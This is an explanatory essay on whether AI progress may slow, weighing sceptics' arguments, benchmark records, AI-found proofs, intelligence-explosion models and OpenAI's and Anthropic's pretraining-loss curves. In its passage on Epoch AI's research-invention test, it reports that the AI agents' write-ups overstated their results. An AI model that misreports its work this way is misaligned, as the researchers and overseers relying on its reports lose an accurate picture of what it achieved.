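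The largest training runs would probably stop first. Smaller ones would continue, and if costs halved every eight months, matching a model that costs $10 billion to train today would cost about $160 million after four years. Researchers would still have to find the money to go beyond that model. The most likely result is a slowdown of several years in which researchers keep working on cheaper methods, much as they did during the second AI winter, when they produced TD-Gammon and the postcode reader. If human-level AI needed one more very large training run, it could be delayed until investors returned.

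### Deliberate stops

Companies or governments could also halt AI progress on purpose. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would move past each limit only after showing adequate safeguards (*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, The Next Web, November 2026). These limits start above the human level, so they would not by themselves keep AI below it.

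The suggested measure is perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of seven means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among seven equally likely ones. Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 scaling study and now works at Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on it would also push developers to use more reinforcement learning.

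A ban could stop AI progress before data, computing power or money runs out. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, November 2026). It has not become law and would not bind developers in other countries.

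Efficiency gains make any such rule harder to maintain if it caps training compute. If the compute needed to match a given model halves every eight months, a cap that blocks that model today would allow an equally capable one in two years, unless the government cut the cap to an eighth of its original level.

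## Does human-level ability need ideas that nobody has had yet?

A missing idea is harder to plan for than a shortage of chips, electricity or money, because a company can measure those shortages but nobody can say exactly what the idea is until someone has it. Several well-known researchers think current methods lack something that more compute won't supply, though they disagree about what it is.

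### What the sceptics say is missing

Yann LeCun, who led the work on the Bell Labs postcode reader and later became Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the missing idea is a model of the physical world. A language model has read many descriptions of falling cups, but LeCun thinks it can't foresee the results of its own actions well enough to plan. In lectures in 2024 and 2025, he estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the optic nerves, based on 16,000 waking hours at roughly two million bytes a second. That is about as much data as the training text of a large language model, which a person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read. LeCun concludes that text is too narrow a source. The comparison isn't enough to prove this, since children who are born blind also grow up to reason normally.

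LeCun's alternative, called JEPA, learns from video. No network could predict every pixel of the next frame, because leaves flutter and water ripples more or less at random. A JEPA network instead condenses each part of a video into a list of numbers and predicts the numbers for a hidden part, so it can ignore such details. In June 2025 Meta reported on V-JEPA 2, which had trained on more than a million hours of video and only 62 hours of robot recordings. It guided a robot arm to pick up unfamiliar objects and put them down elsewhere, succeeding in 65% to 80% of attempts. LeCun then left Meta to found a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, around this approach. In January 2026 he told *MIT Technology Review* that language models can't truly reason or plan because they have no model of the world.

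Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who wrote with Lenat about Cyc, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks don't learn abstract rules and are therefore unreliable. In one early experiment, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which end in 0. When he gave it a row of ten 1s, it copied the first nine correctly and turned the last into a 0. A person would have guessed that the rule was to copy the number, but the network had learned each digit separately, and the last one had always been 0 in training.

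Marcus wants to combine neural networks with symbolic programs, which apply rules exactly. In a July 2025 essay, he argued that o3 and Grok 4 had started to do this by writing and running computer code. This makes his position hard to test, because he can count a language model's success as evidence for his view if the model had help from a conventional program.

François Chollet, who wrote the deep-learning software Keras, is more concerned with learning from few examples. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its existing knowledge and experience. By this definition, great skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence if it took enormous practice to acquire. In 2019 he published a test called ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second,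 then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorised answers should be useless.

Ilya Sutskever's doubts are more surprising, because he helped create AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, which did more than any other company to make scaling the dominant strategy. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared them with a student who practises for programming contests for 10,000 hours and wins, but has a worse career than a classmate who practised for 100 hours. Sutskever wants a system that learns a job by doing it, as a new employee does, and he guessed that building one would take five to 20 years. A few days later he clarified online that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that "something important will continue to be missing". If he is right,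 AI performance scores could rise for years without any sign of the problem.

Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute asks whether models get the right answers for the right reasons. In an October 2025 study, she and her colleagues gave o3 and other models simple ARC-style puzzles and asked them to state the rule behind each answer. When the grids were in text form, o3 solved about as many puzzles as people did, but its rules relied more often on incidental features of the examples, such as the numbers that stood for colours, than on the intended concepts, such as "inside" or "on top of". Such rules fail on puzzles that lack those features. At the NeurIPS conference that December, Mitchell urged researchers to test AI the way psychologists test babies and animals, by varying each task until they have ruled out shortcuts.

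### The AAAI survey

Many other researchers share the view of these five. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main professional societies, published its *2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research* report, which included a survey with 475 respondents. 76% considered it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield artificial general intelligence.

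The respondents chose to take part, and about two thirds of them worked in universities, so the survey may not represent the whole field, let alone the companies that train the largest models.

The wording matters more than the sample, because a respondent who thought AI needed one modest improvement could give the same answer as someone who thought the whole field had to start again. The meaning of "current AI approaches" also changes over time. OpenAI had introduced its first reasoning model only six months before the panel reported, and respondents could reasonably have disagreed about whether it counted as scaling or as a new idea. The survey therefore shows that most of these researchers expected scaling to be insufficient, but not that they expected a long wait.

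### Which "AI cannot" claims have fallen?

Confident claims about what neural networks can't do have often proved wrong. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence*, compiled in 2019, collects published arguments from as far back as 1988. Critics said that current methods could not cope with the hierarchical structure of language, combine familiar concepts in new ways, use common sense or answer open-ended questions. Chatbots now do all four every day, though they make mistakes.

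Proponents of the argument about combining concepts tested it themselves. In 2017 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks to turn short commands into actions. A network learned "walk", "walk twice" and many similar commands, but it saw the word "jump" only on its own. When asked to "jump twice", it was right only about 1% of the time. In 2023 the same two researchers published a training method that largely solved the problem for an ordinary transformer. They trained it on a stream of small invented languages instead of one fixed set of commands, so that it had to practise combining new words. The solution needed no rules built into the network's design, but it did need an idea about training that came six years after the 2017 tests.

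LeCun's best-known argument from arithmetic, that small errors compound with each token, has not held up well either. At one fatal mistake per thousand tokens, an answer of 10,000 tokens would be correct about once in 22,000 attempts. Yet reasoning models routinely write correct answers that long. The argument assumes that no mistake can be undone, but these models often notice an error and go back, and training them to do so was the new idea of 2024.

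ARC is the clearest example of such a claim proving wrong. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024 despite far more investment. At the end of that year, OpenAI's o3, whose training included ARC's public practice puzzles, scored 75.7%. Chollet's team released a harder version in March 2025, on which o3 scored about 3%. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% on it in February 2026. The team has since moved on to small video games without instructions, where the player has to work out both the goal and the rules.

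Both sides can use this history. For four years, scaling brought almost no progress on ARC. Chollet had found a real obstacle, and overcoming it took a different method, which supports the sceptics' premise that some problems need ideas as well as scale. But that method was already in development when the scores looked flat, and AI systems beat the harder version of the test within a year. Chollet responded in 2025 by shortening his forecast for human-level AI from about ten years to about five.

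### Proofs of open problems

Open problems in mathematics are a harder test, because their solutions can't be in the training data. AI systems solved many such problems in 2026.

The Jacobian conjecture is that if a map built from polynomials stretches volumes by the same non-zero factor everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it. By July 2026, Anthropic's model Fable had helped to find a counterexample in three dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settled the decades-old invariant subspace problem with a counterexample, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* on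 the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras (December 2026).

In a 2018 essay quoted by AI Impacts, the sceptic Rodney Brooks suspected that human-level AI would take hundreds of years. He gave examples of other problems that simply take a long time. Physicists needed 99 years to detect the gravitational waves that Einstein had predicted, and Brooks suspected that human-level AI was much more complex than that. Whether P equals NP had been open for 47 years, although it "doesn't require any engineering or production. Just thinking." That question is still open, but on 23 November 2026 first Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of its algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s.

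That theorem compares two ways of adding up products from a square table of numbers, where each product takes one number from every row and column. The determinant subtracts half of the products, which causes so much cancellation that it can be calculated quickly. The permanent adds all of them, and the new proofs show that it has no comparable shortcut. In *VP ≠ VNP* (November 2026), Lance Fortnow called the theorem "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

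AI can now do more than repeat what people have already worked out. Its proofs build on earlier human work, as human proofs do, though experts who examined one OpenAI proof complained that it gave earlier researchers too little credit. Some advances did not need a deep new idea. *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*, published by Quanta Magazine in November 2026, describes AI-assisted searches that broke a record in number theory with a technique from 2006.

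These results are weaker evidence about the abilities on the sceptics' lists. People had chosen and stated the problems long before. A computer program could check the finished arguments line by line, so a system could try thousands of approaches and discard the failures. Proving theorems also doesn't require a system to handle objects or spend months learning a particular job, and Sutskever's contest winner would be good at it too.

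### Tasks without an answer key

In its November 2026 tests, METR added two kinds of task whose answers no program can check. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers judged the designs as they would a colleague's proposal. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, states that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, and that the models scored arguments worse than people did.

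The models' evaluation designs were improving, though. METR rated those of the best models a year earlier as "clearly below the bar" and those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar". A design could presumably clear that bar and still not be worth using. Matt Putz of METR expects that it will remain difficult to establish trends on such tasks. Human judges are slow and expensive, and they disagree, so nobody can collect hundreds of results for each model. In METR's own account of the tests, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also warn that measuring these capabilities is becoming more difficult.

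Epoch AI's evaluation in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) is the most direct test of whether AI can supply a missing idea. AI agents try to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), improves reinforcement learning. Usually a model attempts a problem and receives a single reward for the whole attempt, which doesn't show where it went wrong. With SDPO, the model reassesses its attempt using feedback, such as an error message from a failed program. This shows which words it would have written differently, and training moves the original model towards those choices.

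The agents had never seen SDPO, and they could spend thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol's best method achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement, and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2%. Their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better, but they had learned about SDPO in training, so this was not a test of invention for them.

Even with the idea available to them, the newer models did not get the whole gain from it. Some of the gap between 15% and 100% may therefore come from poor implementation or badly chosen experiments rather than a lack of inspiration. The comparison is also harsh, because SDPO worked well enough for its inventors to publish it, and most ideas that human researchers try don't get that far. A fairer comparison would give the same assignment and budget to a group of human researchers, many of whom might also fall well short of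 SDPO. Owen and Bye present their findings as early results.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand. All six fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on every task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two scored about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level on one task, analysing a data centre. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

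That last weakness is probably the most serious for the hope that AI will find its own missing ideas. A model that can't tell good research from its own mediocre research can't easily improve by trying again. In mathematics, a proof checker can judge the work instead. Outside mathematics, the evidence for a missing ability is strongest for judgement, and considerably stronger than for the older claims about language, common sense or rules. But a score of 82% on real work, and a move across METR's bar in one year, suggest that weak judgement hasn't stopped progress.

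### A clear path or a "quantum leap"?

If current methods lack an idea, AI may help to find it. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and asked whether they saw a clear, continuous path to AI that does AI research. Those at leading companies mostly did, and expected incremental improvements to lead there. Academics more often saw fundamental obstacles that would take conceptual breakthroughs to overcome. One company researcher called the remaining step a "quantum leap".

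The split had exceptions. A professor gave one of the fullest statements of the clear-path view. He described research as a huge search through the decisions that affect a model, from its settings to its training methods, and saw no obstacle to automating what a PhD student does. A PhD student disagreed, arguing that truly important ideas are hard to evaluate because often nobody can tell that an idea will change the field until it has.

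Fifteen of the 25 made a similar distinction between having research ideas and carrying them out, and many expected ideas to be the harder part. Two of them said that AI systems can already produce any number of ideas and that the problem is picking out the good ones. The PhD student added that most ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while machine learning tends to reproduce what is typical in its data.

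Paul Werbos developed an early version of backpropagation, but by his account the experts he showed it to were unimpressed. The field needed someone to recognise the idea's value more than it needed the idea. If leading experts could make that mistake, a model doesn't need perfect judgement to be useful. It might do better than they did just by testing ideas that busy people dismiss.

Field and colleagues asked both groups why they disagreed. Company researchers said they had watched AI overcome one supposed limit after another. Academics pointed to decades of broken promises, and sceptics noted that companies answerable to investors have a reason to exaggerate. People who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join those companies, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Only 25 of the 182 researchers invited took part, and the interviewers chose people to get a range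 of views, so the proportions holding each view can't be generalised to the profession.

One company researcher in these interviews thought that the path would be clear enough to "put it on a calendar" if time horizons kept doubling, and guessed that 40-hour tasks were about five doublings away. As Faisal reported, GPT-6 Astra reached roughly that length by November 2026. The researcher's second threshold was whether a model can evaluate and rank its own answers. Epoch AI's tests suggest that models cannot yet do this reliably.

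### What AI agents do inside the companies

AI systems already carry out complete research projects, at a modest level. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents The AI Scientist, which thinks of a research question, writes the code, runs the experiments and writes up the results. One of its papers passed the first round of peer review at a workshop of a major machine learning conference. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and the team had entered three papers. If each had an average chance, the probability that at least one would get through was 97%, so the result shows competence but not originality.

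OpenAI published figures on more ordinary research work in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). In October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate depended heavily on the kind of work: it was 79% for monitoring training runs, but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, which suggests that OpenAI finds even imperfect agents valuable.

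These agents look much weaker here than on METR's tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared estimates of the length of task that AI can finish 80% of the time. An extrapolation of METR's trend gave 26.7 hours at the start of September. By Naam's calculation, that is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal figures of about 12 and nine minutes. When he used estimates for the same models that the companies had measured, the gap fell to 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google. He says the gap has been widening.

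Benchmark tasks have clear instructions and an automatic check, while real work often has neither, so Naam is right that one shouldn't read METR's chart as a forecast of what AI can do in an office. But the company figures are also biased, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over. As agents get better, researchers give them harder and vaguer work, which holds the success rate down. Some real tasks are also impossible as stated, an objection Naam himself discusses, so a person wouldn't complete 100% of them either.

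We can't learn much about new ideas from either set of figures, because most of the tasks involve carrying out someone else's ideas. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, but people still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

### Could AI research speed itself up indefinitely?

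Better AI can do more AI research, which can produce better AI. Some researchers expect this loop to become strong enough that progress would keep accelerating even if the number of chips and human researchers stayed fixed. They call this a software intelligence explosion. A loop that strong would make a long pause much less likely.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, built an economic model to find out when an intelligence explosion would happen. Research in the model consists of many tasks, and AI progress raises both capability, the share of those tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, the amount of research that AI gets done with a given amount of compute. Neither can replace the other, just as a thousand first-year students can't replace one brilliant researcher and one brilliant researcher can't do everything alone.

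To see why capability matters, suppose AI can do a share α of the tasks and people have to do the rest. Even with unlimited compute, research can't exceed

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

times what the people could achieve alone. Here σ measures how well extra work on some tasks makes up for too little on others. Tadepalli uses a value of 0.61. If AI can do half the tasks, research speeds up at most about sixfold. At 90% the limit is about 370-fold.

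Progress also gets harder as researchers use up the easy ideas. The loop therefore sustains itself only if two returns are both greater than one:

efficiency return = λη/β

capability return = λμ/((1 − σ)β)

In these formulas β is how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ is below one when researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's efforts. As AI technology improves, its efficiency grows at a rate set by η, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks at a rate set by μ. An efficiency return of two would mean that doubling the total research done so far doubles the supply of automated research twice. The next doubling needs only twice as much research, so it comes sooner and progress accelerates. With a return of one half, the supply grows by less than the next doubling needs, and progress slows.

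Tadepalli estimated the capability return from METR's time horizons and the efficiency return from earlier studies of algorithms.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Capability return | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Both central estimates are above one, but the one for efficiency is only barely above. When Tadepalli drew values at random from the likely range of each input, acceleration sustained itself in 49% of the simulations. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of all simulations. The rate at which efficiency is improving accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. An explosion never happened in the fifth of simulations where efficiency improved most slowly, but happened in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

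Better data on efficiency could therefore raise or lower the 49% a lot. In the simulations where the loop fails, technology still improves, only more and more slowly, so the 49% isn't the probability that AI will reach the human level. The model also counts only the compute that runs automated researchers, not the compute for experiments and for training new models, which might hold progress back even if both returns were high.

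Someone who believes in a missing idea would most doubt the model's assumption that the share of tasks AI can do will rise smoothly towards 100%. If current methods can never learn to judge research, that share would stop at some lower level, and so would the speed-up. Even if it stopped at 90%, there could still be a very large increase in research, which human researchers could use to look for the missing idea, though it would help them much less if it stopped at 50%.

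Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, but calculates that this loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger" to sustain itself. He argues that each advance takes exponentially more resources than the last, and that companies may need better AI just to maintain the present pace. On Tadepalli's scale, the loop's present strength would correspond to a return of about 0.1 to 0.2, well below the bottom of Tadepalli's interval for efficiency. The two calculations may not measure quite the same thing, but differences in method alone can hardly explain such a large gap. Naam admits that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and he too asks for better data.

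Ajeya Cotra (2026) draws the opposite conclusion in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She relies on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found a marked speed-up at the company. If such acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She calls that extrapolation naive, and she and Naam disagree about whether the acceleration does compound. Outsiders can't settle that question from METR's assessment, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

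Naam expects AI to progress incredibly fast by the standards of almost any other technology, so his argument is not a case for a stall. Even a loop too weak to cause an explosion could shorten the wait for a missing idea, though how much would depend on the idea. Backpropagation works on a network small enough to learn XOR, so agents running thousands of small experiments would probably have come across it well before 1985. The loop would probably help less with an idea that shows a benefit only in a training run costing billions of dollars, because somebody has to believe in such an idea before there is any proof.

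## Do measurements up to late 2026 show a plateau, a jump or a steady trend?

Researchers disagree about which ideas AI lacks, but they can measure whether its progress has slowed so far. In November 2024, many people thought it had. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Reuters quoted Ilya Sutskever as saying that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued, and Bloomberg reported that new models had disappointed Google and Anthropic too. Sam Altman replied online that "there is no wall".

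OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It charged developers 30 times as much for input as for GPT-4o, and withdrew the model from its developer service that July. By then attention had moved to reasoning models. In December 2024 OpenAI had announced that its reasoning model o3 could solve about 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark on which no earlier model had solved more than 2%. So AI as a whole had not stalled, but the reports could still have been right about pretraining.

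### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Outsiders could check this only two years later, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November. To calculate the loss, you give a model some text, look up the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next, and average the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A model that was always certain and right would have a loss of zero.

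OpenAI measured its models' loss on a fixed set of code from its own codebase, which it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model that began to produce important results in mathematics about 0.76, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the right token.

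*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) presents METR's analysis of pretraining loss in the 13 models OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5. METR fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss falls by 0.022 a year before that date and by 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

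Nine months at the new rate bring as much improvement as 5.3 years at the old one. If we count those nine months as a single advance, they are a discontinuity of about four and a half years, or two to seven years with the other fits. AI Impacts would not have counted any of these, because its threshold was ten years.

The slope before 2026 is a little misleading, because the loss didn't fall evenly. It fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, as much as the fitted line falls in more than three and a half years. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. So OpenAI's pretraining plateaued from early 2023 to the end of 2025.

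GPT-4.5 is an exception. Mowshowitz thinks its loss was similar to that of GPT-5.5, a 2026 model. If so, making the model bigger still lowered the loss, but the model was too expensive for OpenAI to use for long.

Some of the plateau may come from OpenAI's switch to a new tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, with GPT-4o in 2024. Suppose a passage takes 100 tokens at an average loss of 0.90 per token, for a total of 90. If a new tokenizer fits the same passage into 90 tokens, the average rises to 1.00, even though the model predicts the passage equally well. Such a rise could have hidden a real improvement and left the curve looking flat. Mowshowitz isn't sure whether OpenAI corrected for the change.

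He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's whole shape is an artefact of measurement, and that OpenAI admits its test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artefact, and a tokenizer from 2024 would not explain a fall that began in 2026. A change in training data might explain some of the fall. OpenAI tests its models only on code, so training on more code could lower this loss without necessarily making the models better at predicting other text.

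### Why did OpenAI's loss start to fall faster?

AI agents now do some of OpenAI's research, and they may have found better ways to train models. OpenAI may also have used much more compute, or it may have released several years of delayed work at once.

The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues for the backlog explanation. In this account, OpenAI spent two years failing to scale up pretraining, while its researchers kept finding improvements and the company kept acquiring chips. When it solved the problem, it could use the improvements and the chips together. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra. The largest training runs take three or four months, so OpenAI had time to scale up again.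 gw doesn't claim to be certain, but considers the backlog the default explanation.

A rough calculation shows that a backlog could be large enough. By the formula from the 2020 scaling study, cutting the loss by 0.156 from 0.85 takes about 57 times the compute. Compute usually grows about fourfold a year, so two years of missed growth would be 16-fold, and two years of efficiency gains at 2.8-fold a year would raise the total to about 125-fold. The formula was fitted to general text rather than OpenAI's code, so the exact numbers don't mean much.

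AI-assisted research may have contributed, but there is less evidence that it was the main cause. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki thinks AI could help produce a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, which suggests he doesn't think one has happened yet. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute instead of dates. That chart would show how much of the fall came from larger runs and how much from better methods, but not whether people or AI found those methods.

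If gw is right, the loss should soon fall more slowly as the backlog runs out, but if AI-assisted research is responsible, the fast rate should last or increase. At 0.156 a year, OpenAI would go from 0.76 to 0.69 in about five months. At the old rate, that would take more than three years. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked, in a comment Mowshowitz quotes, that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

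### Anthropic's curve

In December, Kaplan replied to OpenAI by publishing a loss curve that runs from Claude 1 to Anthropic's latest internal models. He warned that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

Differences between tokenizers also make loss hard to compare across models. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. If a passage has a total loss of 80, the average loss per token is 0.80 over 100 tokens but 0.62 over 130. Anthropic's models would therefore seem to predict text better than OpenAI's even if both were equally good.

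Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the change was less clear than OpenAI's. Part of the contrast may come from earlier years, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat and Anthropic's kept falling. This fits gw's account well. If one company's pretraining kept improving while another's stood still, the second probably had a problem of its own and had not reached a limit of the method. The comparison is loose, though, because the test data differ.

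### Why capability rose while the loss stayed flat

Pretraining loss can't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Lorica gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which OpenAI released 11 months apart. They had about the same loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. Loss alone would have shown almost no progress in the year when reasoning models arrived.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress of this kind open-weight models have made. Among reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, capability scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. About half the improvement therefore came from something other than a lower loss. Ivanov is unsure whether this also holds for the leading closed models.

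If it does, and if pretraining supplied the other 48% of OpenAI's progress, then a sevenfold speed-up in pretraining should have made OpenAI's capability scores rise almost four times as fast in 2026. But METR found no such change in either the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) or its own index.

On 5 December three METR researchers suggested an explanation, which Techkoll describes as a hypothesis in an unfinished research note. Models differ in their pretraining loss and in how well they use extra output, for example to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's models could have improved mainly at using extra output while the loss was flat, and mainly in pretraining afterwards. Models can write as much as they need on the indices, so both kinds of gain would count and the indices could show a steady rise throughout. This would be a real case of the two successive S-curves in the worked example.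 It is also possible that the loss on OpenAI's code exaggerates the change in 2026.

### How METR measures time horizons

METR measures time horizons on finished models, so the results include the effects of reinforcement learning. Its 228 tasks are mostly in software, and each has written instructions and a program that scores the result. To time a task, METR typically uses about four attempts by software engineers. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one engineer needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Nguyen and Fithian explain that for 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timings and used an expert's figure instead.

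Each AI model then attempts the tasks several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds and t is the time a person needs. α reflects the model's ability, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β). If t is in minutes, α is 4.2 and β is 0.6, the time horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. The same model would have at least an 80% chance of success only on tasks of up to 26 minutes. Both figures measure the time a person needs, and METR ignores how long the model itself works.

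METR originally found that time horizons doubled every seven months. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) shows that the doubling time depends on the start date chosen for the trend.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| From 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| From 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

More recent estimates put growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. That is slower than the rate in the last row of the table, but almost twice as fast as the original trend.

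The choice of tasks affects these numbers. When METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The 95% intervals overlap, at 129 to 211 days for the old set and 107 to 161 for the new one. The same change lowered the time-horizon estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%.

Some of the speed-up may also come from the range between two and 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that progress was easiest. The leading models crossed that range in 2023 and 2024, so they would have seemed to improve unusually fast in those years.

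But time horizons kept growing quickly afterwards. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 214 minutes in August 2025, when many commentators called it a disappointment and again talked of progress stalling. OpenAI's o3, released less than four months earlier, had a time horizon of 121 minutes. By November 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached about a working week. The time horizon had doubled more than four times since o3, about once every four months, and all of those doublings were above 30 minutes. At the old rate, the leading model would have had a time horizon of about 13 hours by then.

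The longest time horizons are the least certain. Of METR's 31 tasks of eight hours or more, people had completed only five under timed conditions, and METR estimated how long the others take. METR's method also ignores people who tried a task and failed. ErnestScribbler found that counting them raises the time horizons by 28% to 47%. That would not change the doubling time much if it affected all models alike. A bigger worry for the trend is that METR may have used stronger engineers on the harder tasks, which would make those tasks seem shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler had no data to test this.

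### The Epoch Capabilities Index and the change in 2024

Software tasks are a narrow basis for judging AI. The ECI combines many benchmarks, including older ones that current models find trivial. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = σ(a(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, a sets how sharply scores rise, and σ is the S-curve function. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

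Models tested on several benchmarks link the benchmarks' scales. Suppose a is 1 and an old benchmark has difficulty 0. Model A scores 90% on it and 20% on a new one, which gives A a capability of 2.2 and the new benchmark a difficulty of 3.6. Model B is tested only on the new benchmark and scores 60%. That gives B a capability of 4.0, so it should score about 98% on the old benchmark. Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks in this way.

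They admit that one number can't fully describe what a model can do. Claude models, for example, did better than the method predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. So the ECI could keep rising even if some abilities had stopped improving.

GPT-4.5 fell behind the trend on the index. On the original scale, GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60 and GPT-4.5 had 2.09. The best models were gaining 0.55 a year, so GPT-4.5 took almost two years to make about 11 months' worth of progress. The small reasoning model o1-mini, released five months before GPT-4.5, had already reached 2.16.

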